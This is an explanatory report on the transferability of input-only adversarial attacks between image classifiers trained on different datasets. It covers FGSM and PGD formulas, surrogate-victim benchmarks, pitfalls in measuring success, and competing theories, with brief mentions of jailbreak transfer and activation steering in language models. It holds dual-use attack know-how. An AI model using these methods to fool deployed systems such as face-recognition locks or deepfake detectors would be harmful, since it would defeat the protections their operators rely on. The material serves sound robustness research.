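# Transferability of input-only adversarial attacks across models trained on different datasets

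## Adversarial inputs, surrogate models and the ways in which training sets differ

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. It is usually a photograph with an added pattern that is too faint for a person to notice but changes an image classifier's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of altered pictures as ostriches. They also found that some altered images fooled other networks, including one trained on an entirely separate set of images.

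Transferability lets an attacker work without access to the model under attack, by computing the altered input on a different model and then submitting it. Most experiments train both models on the same data, so it is less clear than the size of the literature suggests how well this works when the training data differ.

This report covers attacks that change only the input. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, distinguishes them from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. (An attacker with access to a running model's internals could also alter its activations.) Goodfellow adds that an adversarial example does not have to fool the model to count as one. If it did, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100% and could not be used to compare attacks.

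### Computing the perturbation

The input $x$ might be the pixel values of an image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its correct label is $y$, and the model's weights are $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that increases as the model's answer gets worse. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas an attack leaves $\theta$ fixed and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$ to raise the loss.

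A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of $\delta$. Most work on images uses the max norm and requires $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so no pixel value can change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 16/255$, a pixel stored as 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 can take any value from 84 to 116.

The cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

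$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. In the paper that introduced FGSM, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled an example image.

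A linear model with weights $w$ is the simplest case that shows why a small perturbation is enough. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the model's output by $w^\top\delta$. With $n$ input values and weights of average magnitude $m$, choosing $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though each input value changes by at most $\varepsilon$. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the shift is about 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If a coin toss decides each sign and all weights have magnitude $m$, the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

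Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a maximization problem and solve it in many small steps, a method known as projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ clips any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget, and the same iteration without the random start is called I-FGSM. They restarted the search 100,000 times on each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. The conjecture applies only to the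 model whose gradients the attack uses.

An untargeted attack tries to make a model give any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to make it give a particular one. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a face-recognition lock, who would need to be mistaken for someone with access, not just misidentified. In the formulas, a targeted attacker replaces $y$ with the label they want and changes the input to decrease the loss instead of increasing it.

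### Surrogate and victim

Both formulas use gradients, and computing these requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights can run a white-box attack. Without them, the attacker can compute the perturbation on their own surrogate model and submit the perturbed input to the victim model. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the victim misclassifies, though papers differ in which inputs they count. Goodfellow remarks that an attacker who trains the surrogate on their own data depends somewhat on luck. With effort, an attacker who can query the victim can improve the odds by training the surrogate to copy its outputs.

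Most published experiments hide the victim's weights from the attacker but give the attacker the victim's exact training data, as Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. They consider this backwards, since companies often discuss the kinds of model they use but rarely share labeled data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) make much the same criticism in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*.

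The practice has persisted. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and reran them under common settings. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and the test set is 1,000 images compatible with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. The budget is 16/255, which plain I-FGSM spends in ten steps of 1.6/255. The victims are ImageNet classifiers as well. These are the success rates, in percent, for FGSM, I-FGSM and OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark:

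| Model under attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 98.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 98.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 90.6 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 95.3 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 97.1 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 96.3 |

I-FGSM's success rate falls from 99.6% on the surrogate to 36.5% on another convolutional network and 7.5% on ViT, a vision transformer, even without any deliberate change to the training set. One-step FGSM is far weaker on the surrogate but beats I-FGSM on every victim. Wang and colleagues attribute this to I-FGSM's repeated steps overfitting the perturbation to ResNet-50, the surrogate. OPS, which gathers gradients over many randomly transformed copies of the image, closes most of the gap. Poor transfer between two datasets in an older experiment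 may therefore result as easily from the attack as from the data.

Targeted attacks travel worse. One targeted method in the benchmark, SU, succeeds on 100% of images against ResNet-50 and on 6.2% against VGG-16.

### Four grades of difference between training sets

The mildest change is to draw different samples from the same distribution. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two disjoint sets of 30,000, both containing all ten digits.

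A larger change is to collect the data for one task twice. Alecci and colleagues gathered pictures of cats and dogs separately through Bing and Google. They discarded duplicates and bad images and kept 10,000 from each search engine, half cats and half dogs. A surrogate trained on the Bing set and a victim trained on the Google set perform the same task, but their training data reflect any differences in how the two search engines select pictures. Alecci and colleagues also varied the architecture and class balance. The surrogate and victim can therefore match or differ in source, architecture and balance, which makes eight combinations. Only the combination in which the source alone differs isolates the effect of the data.

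The two models may also be trained on different classes. Richards and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained each model on 50 of them. They varied the share of classes that the two models had in common from 2% to 100%, and within the shared classes they varied how many images the two training sets shared. Each model was trained on half of the original data regardless of overlap, so that training set size could not explain the results. This mismatch in classes occurs in practice in malware detection, where anti-virus products sort malicious programs into families under very different sets of labels.

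Training sets differ most when the domain or the task itself changes, as when the source dataset consists of paintings and the target dataset of ImageNet photographs. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which a generator, a network that outputs perturbations, is trained on paintings or cartoons and then perturbs photographs. However, the generator is trained against an already trained classifier, which has its own training set, so how foreign the source data are depends on both datasets.

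This ordering is based on the kind of difference between training sets, not on a measured distance, so each grade may not reduce the attack's success more than the one before.

### Models that did not start from scratch

A model described as trained on one dataset has often begun with weights learned on another. To see what that involves, split the classifier into an encoder $\phi$, which turns an input into a vector of features, and a final linear layer:

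$$f(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

If the weights of $\phi$ no longer change, its outputs are frozen features, and a given image yields the same vector whatever task someone builds on top. Freezing gives no protection against the attacks above, because an attacker can still compute gradients through $\phi$ back to the pixels. In an early example, Szegedy and colleagues built a car detector on the fixed features of a network trained without labels on about 10 million YouTube images, and found faint perturbations that made the detector miss cars.

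A linear probe trains only $W$ and $b$, using labeled data from the target task. The matrix $W$ has one row per class and one column per feature, so ten classes and 2,048 features require only 20,490 trained numbers, including $b$. This makes the method suitable for tasks with little labeled data. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) omits $b$ and tests how well a linear boundary can separate the classes in the pretrained features. The resulting accuracy is a standard measure of knowledge transfer, the benign reuse of what a model has learned. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) cautions that good probe results on tidy benchmarks may overstate how robust the frozen features are.

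Fine-tuning also trains the encoder on the target data, starting from the pretrained weights. It usually fits the new task better than a linear probe does, but it can be less accurate on other data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports average accuracies of 85.1% for fine-tuning and 82.9% for linear probes on data like the training data, but 59.3% and 66.2% on data from shifted distributions. Fine-tuning complicates the study of attack transfer across datasets, because a surrogate and a victim fine-tuned on unrelated datasets may still derive from the same pretrained model.

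### Three traps in measuring success

A victim model misclassifies some clean images, so an attack's measured success depends on how those errors are counted. Suppose a victim classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly. After the attack it gets 35 wrong, of which 18 were already wrong and 17 are new errors. Counting every error gives a success rate of 35%. Counting only the images that it first got right gives 17 out of 80, or about 21%. Its accuracy drops by 15 points, from 80% to 65%. The gap between these three measures of the same attack widens when a change of dataset makes the victim less accurate on clean inputs.

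Szegedy and colleagues tested a linear MNIST classifier so heavily regularized that it misclassifies 21.2% of the clean training images. Its error rate is 22.7% on adversarial images made for a less regularized linear model and 21.1% on those made for a small neural network. Treating these error rates as attack success rates would suggest that about a fifth of the attacks transferred, even though the classifier makes about as many errors on clean images.

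The formula in Wang and colleagues' benchmark counts every misclassified image. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a fooling rate that is divided by the number of adversarial examples that already fooled the surrogate, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026), a recent benchmark, labels two of its attack cases cross-dataset, although all its detectors were trained on the same dataset, FaceForensics++. The label refers to the attacked images, which come from Celeb-DF-V2. PGD succeeds on 99.6% of images in the white-box case, 89.8% across architectures, and 65.1% and 66.7% in the two cross-dataset cases. In the 65.1% case, the surrogate and the victim are the same model, so the result provides little evidence about transfer between training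 sets. Some of that 65.1% is also likely to be ordinary error, because the success rate covers all attacked samples and the undefended detectors are much worse on Celeb-DF-V2 images even before any attack. Their AUC (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect) averages 79.8 on those images, against 95.4 on FaceForensics++.

The second problem is that a large enough perturbation causes errors simply as noise. A control with random noise of equal size helps separate this effect from transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues ran one on their two MNIST halves. Minimal perturbations made for a network trained on one half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network trained on the other, against 2.4% for noise of about the same strength. When they amplified the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that strength. The amplified attack clearly transfers,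 while the minimal one has only a small effect beyond noise. Perturbation budgets have also grown since the early work, and 16/255 is about nine times the 0.007 in the GoogLeNet example.

Finally, misclassification loses its meaning when the two models have different label sets. If the surrogate has learned about tractors and the victim has not, every answer that the victim gives to a picture of a tractor is wrong. Richards and colleagues therefore test only on held-out images $D_O$ from the classes that both models know, and define success as the victim's loss of accuracy there:

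$$\text{success} = \mathrm{acc}(V, D_O) - \mathrm{acc}(V, A(D_O))$$

where $V$ is the victim and $A$ the attack. The subtraction takes care of clean errors as well. If the models share no class at all, $D_O$ is empty. The experimenter then has to attack images from the victim's own task, for which the surrogate has no correct label to move away from, and score the result against the victim's labels. Counting changed predictions is another way out, but it credits the attacker even when the victim switches from a wrong answer to the right one.

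## Changing the input versus changing a model's internal representation

An attacker can perturb the image or, with access to the running model, leave the image unchanged and perturb the feature vector $\phi(x)$ or the output of any earlier layer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 conference paper first released in October 2025, argues that attacks on the input transfer readily, while attacks on the representation transfer only if the two models' internal geometries correlate.

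If this argument is right, changing the input should help an attacker whose surrogate and victim models were trained on different datasets. Such models rarely have matching features, but they can take the same image as input. However, the proof behind the argument rests on strict premises that don't hold when the datasets differ.

### Where an attack is computed and where it is applied

Many transfer methods are misleadingly called "feature space attacks". *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* describes them as creating noise that manipulates the surrogate's intermediate layers, but the surrogate's features appear only in the objective, and the victim still receives an ordinary image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of an image generator, meaning the compact codes from which the generator produces pictures, but its output is also an image. This report counts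 both kinds of attack as input-only.

In a representation-space attack, the attacker inserts a vector of activations into the victim model's computation. This requires far more access than submitting a picture, and it can produce activations that no permitted change to the input would produce. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, compared the two kinds of attack on pretrained models for graph data, such as citation networks. On GraphAny, the best input attack cut accuracy by 98%, against 99% for a direct attack on the representation. On OpenGraph, the figures were 30% and 99%. Kumar and Mishra therefore treat the representation figures as upper bounds on what an attacker could do through the input.

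### Two networks that compute the same function

The proof starts from a network with a single output, $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, with $H$ features and last-layer weights $w$. For any invertible $H \times H$ matrix $Q$, define a second network by

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

Its output is $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$. The two networks have different features and last-layer weights, but they produce the same output on every input.

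That includes perturbed inputs, so if adding $\delta$ to the image changes the first network's output from $f(x)$ to $f(x+\delta)$, it changes the second network's output by the same amount. This holds for any perturbation budget, however nonlinear $\phi$ is.

Now let $\delta$ be a vector of $H$ numbers and add it to the features instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second network's output changes by $\tilde w\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$. The harm is equal only if

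$$w\cdot(Q\delta) = w\cdot\delta$$

and for most choices of $Q$ it is not.

Suppose there are two features, $w = (3, -1)$, $Q$ swaps the features, and a positive output means "cat". The second network's weights are then $(-1, 3)$. A cat picture with features $(1, 2)$ in the first network has features $(2, 1)$ in the second, and both networks output 1. Subtracting 1 from the first feature lowers the first network's output to $-2$, so it no longer classifies the picture as a cat. The same subtraction raises the second network's output to 2, which strengthens its correct classification. Swaps like this are realistic because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary and depends on how training started.

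### How much of the harm survives a random rotation

To put a number on the loss, the first version of the paper takes $Q$ to be a random rotation (strictly, a random orthogonal matrix, which may also include a reflection). It gives the attacker the best possible perturbation for the first network. Under a budget $\varepsilon$ in the Euclidean norm, that perturbation points along $w$:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

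It changes the first network's output by $\varepsilon\|w\|$ and the second network's by $\varepsilon\, w\cdot(Qw)/\|w\|$. Dividing the second change by the first gives the transfer ratio

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. At $R = 1$ all the harm carries over, and at $R = 0$ none does. A negative $R$ means that the perturbation pushes the second network the wrong way for the attacker.

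A random rotation sends $w$ in a uniformly random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in $H$ dimensions. Positive and negative values are equally likely, which makes the mean 0. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the variance of $R$ is $1/H$. For large $H$ the distribution is close to normal, and the average size of $R$, ignoring its sign, is about

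$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, passes 512 features to its last layer. With $H = 512$, the formula gives an average of about 3.5% of the effect carrying over, and half the time it has the wrong sign. The proof bounds the probability that $|R|$ reaches $t$ by $2\exp(-(H-1)t^2/2)$, so the chance that at least a fifth of the effect carries over in either direction is below 1 in 10,000. A bigger budget does not reliably help, because an attacker who does not know the sign of $R$ may be strengthening the victim's correct answer.

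### Ten classifiers that differ only in their random seed

The first version of the paper also tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in random seed. All were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks were targeted, and each used a universal perturbation, one that had to work on many images. The experimenters optimized each perturbation on one network, applying it either to the raw image or to the output of a chosen layer, and then tried it on the others.

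Both kinds of attack worked on the network they were computed on. The image perturbations also worked on the other networks, about as often or slightly less often, but the layer perturbations did not, whichever layer the experimenters chose. The 2026 version reports that representation-space attacks also fail to transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

The ten networks have the same architecture, so a perturbation made for one layer fits the corresponding layer of every other network, and a size mismatch cannot explain the failure. Mismatched coordinates could explain it, because the networks may learn the same features but arrange them differently across neurons. However, networks with different seeds may also learn somewhat different features, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A cleaner test would match up the neurons of two networks before repeating the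 attack.

The same project found this pattern in language models and vision-language models too, but feature-level attacks transferred there when the models' representations were aligned.

### What "aligned" means

The project fine-tuned one language model into 13 variants using three different datasets, then measured their alignment on ordinary text. For the same text, the average cosine between the feature vectors of two variants was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Fine-tuning on different data barely changed the variants' coordinates because they all started from the same weights.

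A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), gave less clear-cut results. It was above 0.99 between the variants but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 between independent models, because CKA compares which inputs a model represents as similar and ignores the coordinates. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, point out that CKA treats two representations as equivalent if they differ only by a rotation. The two networks in the proof would therefore score a perfect 1 under any rotation, even though almost nothing of a feature perturbation carries over between them, so a high CKA score is not evidence that such an attack will transfer.

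Similar internal geometry may still help predict whether input attacks transfer, since these attacks do not depend on the coordinates of the features. In language models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that input attacks transfer better between models with more similar representations, and Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, reduced transfer by pushing one model's representations away from another's. Internal geometry therefore matters for both kinds of attack. A feature perturbation needs matching coordinates to transfer, while for an input perturbation, similar geometry is more plausibly a sign that the two models respond to inputs in similar ways.

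The project also treats image attacks on vision-language models as, in effect, representation-space attacks, because each model converts images into its own internal format. This classification looks too broad, since *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports image attacks that transfer well between multimodal models. The first version of the project's paper already acknowledged some earlier successes of this kind and noted that those attacks had different goals from its own, which may explain part of the disagreement.

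### Why a linear probe survives the same rotation

The rotation that ruins a feature perturbation does no harm to the ordinary reuse of features. Suppose a linear probe with weights $W$ works well on the features $\phi(x)$. On the rotated features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, a probe with weights $WQ$ gives exactly the same outputs:

$$(WQ)\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = W\phi(x)$$

Nobody has to know $Q$ to find these weights. Training a new probe on labeled target data finds weights that are just as good, because every classifier available on the old features is also available on the new ones. A rotation leaves even the usual penalty on large weights unchanged, since $WQ$ has the same overall size as $W$. (A general invertible $Q$ can stretch some features and shrink others, which may matter when labeled data are scarce.)

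A linear probe and a feature perturbation both depend on the encoder's coordinates, but only the probe is refitted for each encoder. Good results with frozen features therefore do not by themselves show that two encoders are vulnerable to the same feature perturbation. An input perturbation needs no refitting because both models take the same pixels as input.

Refitting a feature perturbation to another model can also make it work there. The evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to a language model's activations to change its behavior. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses least squares to fit a linear map between two models, then uses the map to transfer steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models to a larger one. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to the originals. *Linear Representation Transferability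 Hypothesis* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a map between the models' hidden states.

*VERS* (2026) reports that a direction found in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters still had its intended effect in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters. However, the strength of the intervention had to be adjusted for each model, and all the models came from one family. In a harder test, the small model's tools rebuilt the internal states of larger models through maps between the models. The rebuilt states kept only 33% to 39% of the original variation, compared with 63% when the tools rebuilt the small model's own states.

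Fitting maps like those in *VERS* requires recording both models' activations on the same text, so an attacker cannot do it without access to the victim model's internals.

An attack vector can fail to transfer between datasets even when the coordinates of the representations match perfectly. Kumar and Mishra computed a single vector on Cora, a citation network, and added it unchanged to the same model's representations of other citation networks. At the larger of two budgets, its success rate was 0.76 on Cora but 0.06 on PubMed, a more distant network, which is no better than a random vector. Confining the vector to sixteen directions that the domains share lowered its success rate to 0.51 on Cora and raised it to 0.22 on PubMed. The coordinates were the same throughout, so the differences between the datasets limited transfer.

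### What would have to hold for different datasets

The proof assumes that the two networks compute identical functions, so input attacks transfer between them by definition. Trained networks at best agree on most natural images, which is a much weaker property. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested ImageNet classifiers on 500 images that every model under comparison classified correctly. PGD perturbations computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 fooled ResNet-50 on all the images, but fooled three classifiers with other architectures on 3.4%, 1.4% and 3.6% of them. Targeted perturbations never succeeded on those three, even with a budget of 16/255.

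A shared architecture did not guarantee transfer either. Perturbations from the standard ResNet-50 fooled an attack-resistant ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and the rate in the opposite direction was 5.6%. The choice of surrogate can matter a great deal. PGD perturbations computed on an attack-resistant Swin-B fooled standard classifiers 78.5% of the time on average at a budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that with such a large budget, some of this success may come from plain damage to the image.

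These figures are consistent with the CIFAR-10 experiment, where all ten networks had the same architecture, training images and training procedure. They show that the near-perfect transfer in that experiment depends on more than the attack being on the input. Because the networks shared a dataset, the experiment cannot show what happens when the datasets differ. The first version of the paper acknowledges that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, and says a fuller theory should consider factors such as the order of the training data.

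For the argument to extend, a surrogate $f$ and a victim $g$ trained on different datasets would have to respond alike to the perturbation itself. Agreement on clean images is not enough. For a small perturbation, the response depends on the gradient with respect to the input. If the attacker spends a Euclidean budget along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's change divided by the surrogate's is approximately

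$$\frac{\|\nabla_x g\|}{\|\nabla_x f\|}\,\cos\big(\nabla_x f,\, \nabla_x g\big)$$

This cosine is the transfer ratio with input gradients in place of $w$ and $Qw$. It is 1 for networks that compute the same function. If the two gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the formula for $\mathbb{E}|R|$ would give a typical cosine of about 0.002 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is smaller than the 0.035 for rotated features. Sharing the same input pixels makes the two gradients comparable but does not by itself align them.

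In practice, the two models also have to receive the same pixels, but datasets often differ in image size. If the victim model shrinks a 224×224 image to 32×32, it merges each 7×7 block of pixels into one, which may average out much of a fine-grained perturbation.

If two models share neither weights nor training images, any alignment between their gradients must come largely from what their datasets have in common and from similarities in how they learn. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues derived conditions on the data distribution that are sufficient for transfer between simple kinds of model. They also constructed cases in which adversarial examples do not transfer. Every attack they considered changed the input rather than a model's internal representation.

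## Why one perturbation can fool models trained on different data

A perturbation computed on a surrogate model harms a victim model only if it also raises the victim's loss. Researchers have traced this shared effect to similar gradients, to fragile patterns that both models learned from their data, and to decision boundaries that lie close together. These explanations overlap, but they imply different effects from changing the dataset.

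### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the victim's loss on the perturbed input. They assume that this loss is roughly linear within the budget, which is reasonable for small perturbations or for models whose loss curves little. Let $\hat\ell$ be the surrogate's loss and $\ell$ the victim's. If the attacker spends a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss rises by

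$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|\,\cos\big(\nabla_x\hat\ell,\ \nabla_x\ell\big)$$

Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the victim's input gradients. If the victim's gradient has norm 3, the budget is 0.5 and the alignment is 0.2, the transferred attack raises the victim's loss by 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A direct attack on the victim has an alignment of 1, so it raises the loss by 1.5.

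Two models can be vulnerable to the same perturbation even when most of what raises the loss differs between them. An alignment of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, which is close to perpendicular, but unrelated directions in a 224 by 224 image typically have a cosine of only about 0.002. The transferred perturbation therefore raises the loss roughly 100 times as much as random noise of the same length.

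For attacks under the max norm, such as FGSM, transfer depends on where the signs of the two gradients match. If they match on pixels that carry 60% of the victim's total gradient magnitude, the attack gains on that 60% and loses on the other 40%, so it has 20% of the effect of a direct attack.

Demontis and colleagues identify two further factors. One is the size of the victim's gradient, which multiplies the harm from any surrogate. Stronger regularization tends to shrink it, although they warn against comparing gradient sizes between different learning algorithms. The other is the variability of the surrogate's loss at an attack point $x$:

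$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat\ell(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat\ell(x,y)\big]^2$$

The average runs over training sets $D$ drawn from the same distribution. If $V$ is large, the attack may reach a peak in the loss that exists only because of the specific images the surrogate was trained on. This factor involves the training data directly, but it covers only new samples from the same source, so it doesn't account for a change of source.

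Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on the eights and nines of MNIST. They trained victims on 5,900 images and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, using linear models, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. Surrogate-victim pairs with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transferred to direct attack error, and the correlation was statistically significant. Strongly regularized surrogates produced better attacks on average. The victims' error rates under attack were similar when the surrogate's training set was cut to 20%, or 1,180 images. On an easy task like this, an attacker with a small sample from the victim's data distribution does almost as well as one with the victim's own images.

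Explaining transfer by gradient alignment comes close to restating the result. To first order, a perturbation transfers because the two models' gradients align, and measuring that alignment requires the victim's gradients. The formula alone is not enough to predict whether a perturbation will transfer between models trained on two particular datasets.

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained surrogates on versions of the victim's training set altered by blending pairs of images, pasting patches from one image into another, blanking out patches, or softening the labels. Each alteration reduced gradient alignment, generally by more when it was stronger, and made the surrogate worse for transfer attacks. These shifts are mild, since every altered set starts from the victim's own images, but the effect is in the direction one would expect from truly different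 datasets.

### Predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse

Why would independently trained models have aligned gradients at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the cause lies in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labeled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

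$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. An animal's ears might be a robust feature of cat pictures, while a faint texture that is more common in cat pictures might be non-robust, because an attacker can reverse it without visibly changing the image. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier uses both kinds of feature. Two classifiers trained on separate samples from the same distribution are likely to learn the same faint texture, and reversing it then fools both.

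To show that such patterns are predictive, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled. They perturbed each training image until a trained classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled the image with that class. For example, an image that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". Finally, they trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

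In one version they chose each wrong class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every image of one class received the same wrong label. The fixed rule makes the test harder, because a classifier that learned from the visible content would learn a consistently wrong answer. These are the accuracies on the original test sets, in percent:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
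|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must contain class information that a new model can learn and use on clean images.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the fixed-label images made with a ResNet-50. When an architecture scored higher on the original test set after this training, ordinarily trained versions of it also tended to be more easily fooled by perturbations transferred from the ResNet-50. This is expected if transfer depends on models learning the same fragile patterns, although five architectures is a small sample.

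If this explanation is correct, one perturbation can fool models trained on different data only when the fragile pattern it changes predicts the labels in both datasets. Two collections of cat and dog photographs could look alike and still differ in such patterns, perhaps because their sources compress images differently. Visual similarity would then be a poor guide to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues did not test this, since each of their experiments stayed within one dataset.

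### Objections to the fragile-pattern account

Goh (2019) suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the new classifier in the random-label experiment may also learn from faint robust cues in the perturbations. Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy, which leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. The objection is also weaker for the fixed-label version, where robust features point to the wrong class.

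A more searching reply came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which describes adversarial examples made so as not to transfer. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 called $f$ on CIFAR-10, along with ten others, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, that differed from it in their random starting weights. The attack minimizes

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

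so it pushes $f$ toward the wrong class while keeping the other ten correct. With a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD succeeded on 99.6% of images against $f$ and on 52.1% against a freshly trained network. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% against $f$ but only 0.8% against the new network. Under a Euclidean budget of 2.5, the change of attack cut transfer from 82.5% to 1.7%.

These perturbations also failed the relabeling test. A classifier trained on the perturbed images with fixed wrong labels scored 2.5% on the original CIFAR-10 labels, compared with 23.7% when ordinary PGD made the perturbations. The lower-scoring classifier had learned the images' visible content, and it assigned 75.9% of clean test images to the wrong class that had replaced their true class in training.

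Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no fragile patterns in any reasonable sense, which is to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted 10,000 examples, a tenth of them mislabeled, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training early produced a robust classifier, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

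Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful patterns. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer and that a new classifier learns nothing from them, which fits their trend line. This answer seems right about transfer. Nakkiran showed that a model has weaknesses of its own as well as ones it shares with other models, and an attack can be steered toward either. An attack that fails to transfer between models trained on different datasets may therefore have exploited a weakness that only the surrogate has, even if the datasets share fragile patterns.

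Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later challenged the non-robust feature explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that these features are useful in supervised learning but much less so in contrastive learning, masked image modeling and diffusion models, which learn without class labels. They call the features shortcuts that belong to a training paradigm. If so, two models trained in different ways may share few non-robust features even when their images come from the same source. In experiments that change both the dataset and the training method, a drop in transfer attributed to the data would then be partly due to the method.

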